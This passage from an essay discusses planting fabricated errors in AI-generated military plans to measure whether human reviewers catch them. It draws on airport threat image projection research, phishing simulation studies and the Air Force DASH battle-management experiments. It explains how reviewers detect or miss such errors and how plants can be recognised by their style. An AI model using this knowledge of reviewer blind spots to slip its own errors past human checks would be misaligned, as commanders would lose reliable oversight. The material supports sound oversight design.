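where r is the original reliability and k is how many times longer the new test is. In the first six months, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. By the formula, 20 images would have given about 0.33, so two-thirds of the variation between screeners would have been luck. Buser and colleagues cite advice to aim for at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone, which took 159 images. At five plants per order, an officer would have to review 32 orders to face that many. A headquarters should therefore use plants to compare tempos or tools and avoid ranking its officers by them.

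Reliability fell over the four years because screeners began to find nearly all the false weapons, so their scores hardly differed. By the last six months, reaching a reliability of 0.7 required 189 images. The screeners may have become more skilled, but they may also have come to recognize the pictures, since the airport had to replace only about a tenth of them each year. Officers also talk to each other, so if a staff college gave every class the same invented checkpoint, its detection rate could rise without anyone reviewing more carefully.

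Screeners can also recognize plants that look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate the realism of 600 projected images. About a third looked unrealistic, either because of a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or because no terrorist would put a weapon in that spot. The share was 65 percent when the system had placed the weapon among loose items in a tray and 8 percent when it had used a bag. The researchers expect TIP scores to overstate how many real threats screeners would catch, but they think TIP is still useful for comparing screeners.

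An officer who writes a plant into an order could make it look artificial by using a phrase the model never would. The control team can test for this by showing the draft to people who have neither the sources nor any knowledge of the plan. If these readers can pick out the plants, they are recognizing the style, and the team should have the model rewrite the sentences around the plants. Someone outside the team could also approve the plants, much as the UK's Department for Transport approves the library of false images for British screening equipment.

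False weapons also make targets more common. The system at the airport in Buser and colleagues' study put them in 2.9 percent of images. Airports regard the increase as a benefit because people miss more targets when targets are rare, but it is a problem for measurement. If 4 of 200 claims in a draft are already false, adding 20 plants raises the prevalence from 2 to 12 percent, and reviewers may search harder than they would in ordinary work. Five plants raise it to only 4.5 percent. The team could estimate the effect by giving some reviewers drafts with two plants and others drafts with ten.

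### Simulated phishing and the cost to trust

Phishing is fraud by email, usually to steal passwords. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations and count how many people click. Unlike a TIP score, a click rate usually comes from a test that employees don't know is happening.

How often people act on a simulated phishing email depends heavily on the email. Rizzoni, Magalini and colleagues (2022), in *Phishing simulation exercise in a large hospital*, tested over 6,000 staff in Italy three times and found that they were much more likely to act on a customized email than on a general one. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a South African experiment with more than 25,000 users in which the most enticing of four emails involved a pornographic scam. Likewise, a headquarters that reports a higher detection rate this year than last may just have planted fabrications that were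 easier to spot. It can check by reusing some of last year's fabrications with officers who have never seen them.

Repeated tests may teach reviewers to spot planted fabrications without making them better at finding the model's own errors. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* covers more than 2.9 million simulated emails at six hospitals. The median click rate was 16.7 percent, and repeated campaigns were associated with lower odds of clicking. Hospital employees may have become more careful with all suspicious email, or they may have learned what the simulations looked like. To distinguish between these effects in military staff work, the control team could compare how many of the model's own errors reviewers find before and after a series of tests. Counting those errors requires a full check of each order without a time limit.

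Failing a test does not necessarily teach people anything, either. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. The kind of training that companies commonly give during phishing simulations did not make employees more resistant to phishing and may have made them more susceptible. A short lesson after an officer misses a planted fabrication could similarly have no effect or make the officer overconfident, so a headquarters should test its training before relying on it.

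*Breaking Bad Email Habits* summarizes a 2017 experiment in which 355 university students and staff received training in mindfulness, training in rules, or no training. Ten days later, the researchers sent them a fake email asking for their university passwords. The mindfulness group was less likely to give up a password than either of the other groups. A similar delay is worth using with reviewers, since those tested an hour after a lesson may still be thinking about it.

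Lain and colleagues had better results with employees' reports of suspicious email. Reports from many people exposed new phishing campaigns quickly, the extra work was acceptable, and employees kept reporting over long periods. In an exercise, the battalions that receive an order could report errors in the same way. The control team would learn how many planted fabrications the brigade's reviewers missed but someone in a battalion noticed, and how long that took.

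Planted fabrications can also damage trust. An officer who learns that a colleague put a false boundary into her annex may doubt that colleague's next document, or spend the next exercise looking for plants instead of reviewing the plan. If missed plants go on her record, she may query every claim to protect herself. These are guesses, since no known study has measured these effects in a military staff.

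The safest approach is probably to tell everyone beforehand that some drafts contain planted errors, without saying which, and to report results by group. The screeners at the European airport also knew that the system was measuring them. Announcing the test will make reviewers more suspicious than usual, so they will probably do better than they do every day. But if officers miss 40 percent of the planted errors even when they expect them, their commander still has good reason to act.

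### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run some of the best-known public tests of AI-generated military plans in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In events lasting about two weeks in Las Vegas, developers build tools for battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle. The organizers then compare crews who use the tools with crews who don't.

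The DASH 2 experiment in mid-2025 was about matching weapons to targets. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than people alone, with similar accuracy. In one case, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 percent. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Maj. Gen. Robert Claude of the Space Force was more cautious. He remembered ten options from the machine and three from people, a much smaller gap, and said not all of the machine's were viable. For example, it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. This error would make a good planted fabrication because a real tool made this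 kind of mistake and a reviewer can catch it by checking the weather report.

*Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, a military press release from DVIDS, reports the quality of plans in DASH 3, in which the tools produced whole courses of action. The best tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of their plans were viable. People working without the tools took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. These percentages don't measure how well people spotted bad plans, because an operator who approved every plan from the best tools would have been right 97 percent of the time without checking anything.

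Col. John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind the series, also said that his team "didn't observe hallucinations" during DASH 3. That is hard to interpret without knowing what share of hallucinations the observers would have caught. Suppose there were three. Observers who catch 60 percent of hallucinations would miss all three about 6 percent of the time, while observers who catch only 25 percent would miss all three 42 percent of the time. Planting some fabrications in the outputs would have shown which detection rate was closer. It is also unclear how many of the tools used language models.

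Later events focused more on speed and workload. In May 2026 the Air Force linked several tools in an experiment called MASH. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), one battle manager said his team now completed five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour it used to need for one. That leaves about ten minutes for each, including any checking. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* mentions workload data from a more recent event.

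None of these public accounts mentions planted errors or reports how many bad suggestions operators accepted. The Air Force's researchers may have unpublished figures on this, since the 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on operators' performance. If the graders judged each machine-made plan separately, they could work out how many of the bad plans the operators approved.

Relying on the tools' own mistakes would be slow, though. Showing a drop in detection from 60 to 40 percent would require 95 bad plans at each tempo, and at 97 percent viability, operators would have to judge nearly 3,200 plans to see that many. Planting bad plans would be quicker, and DASH 3 already had a way to do it. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people manually announced weather effects such as the closure of an airfield. They could also have inserted a plan that still used the closed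 airfield and recorded who approved it.
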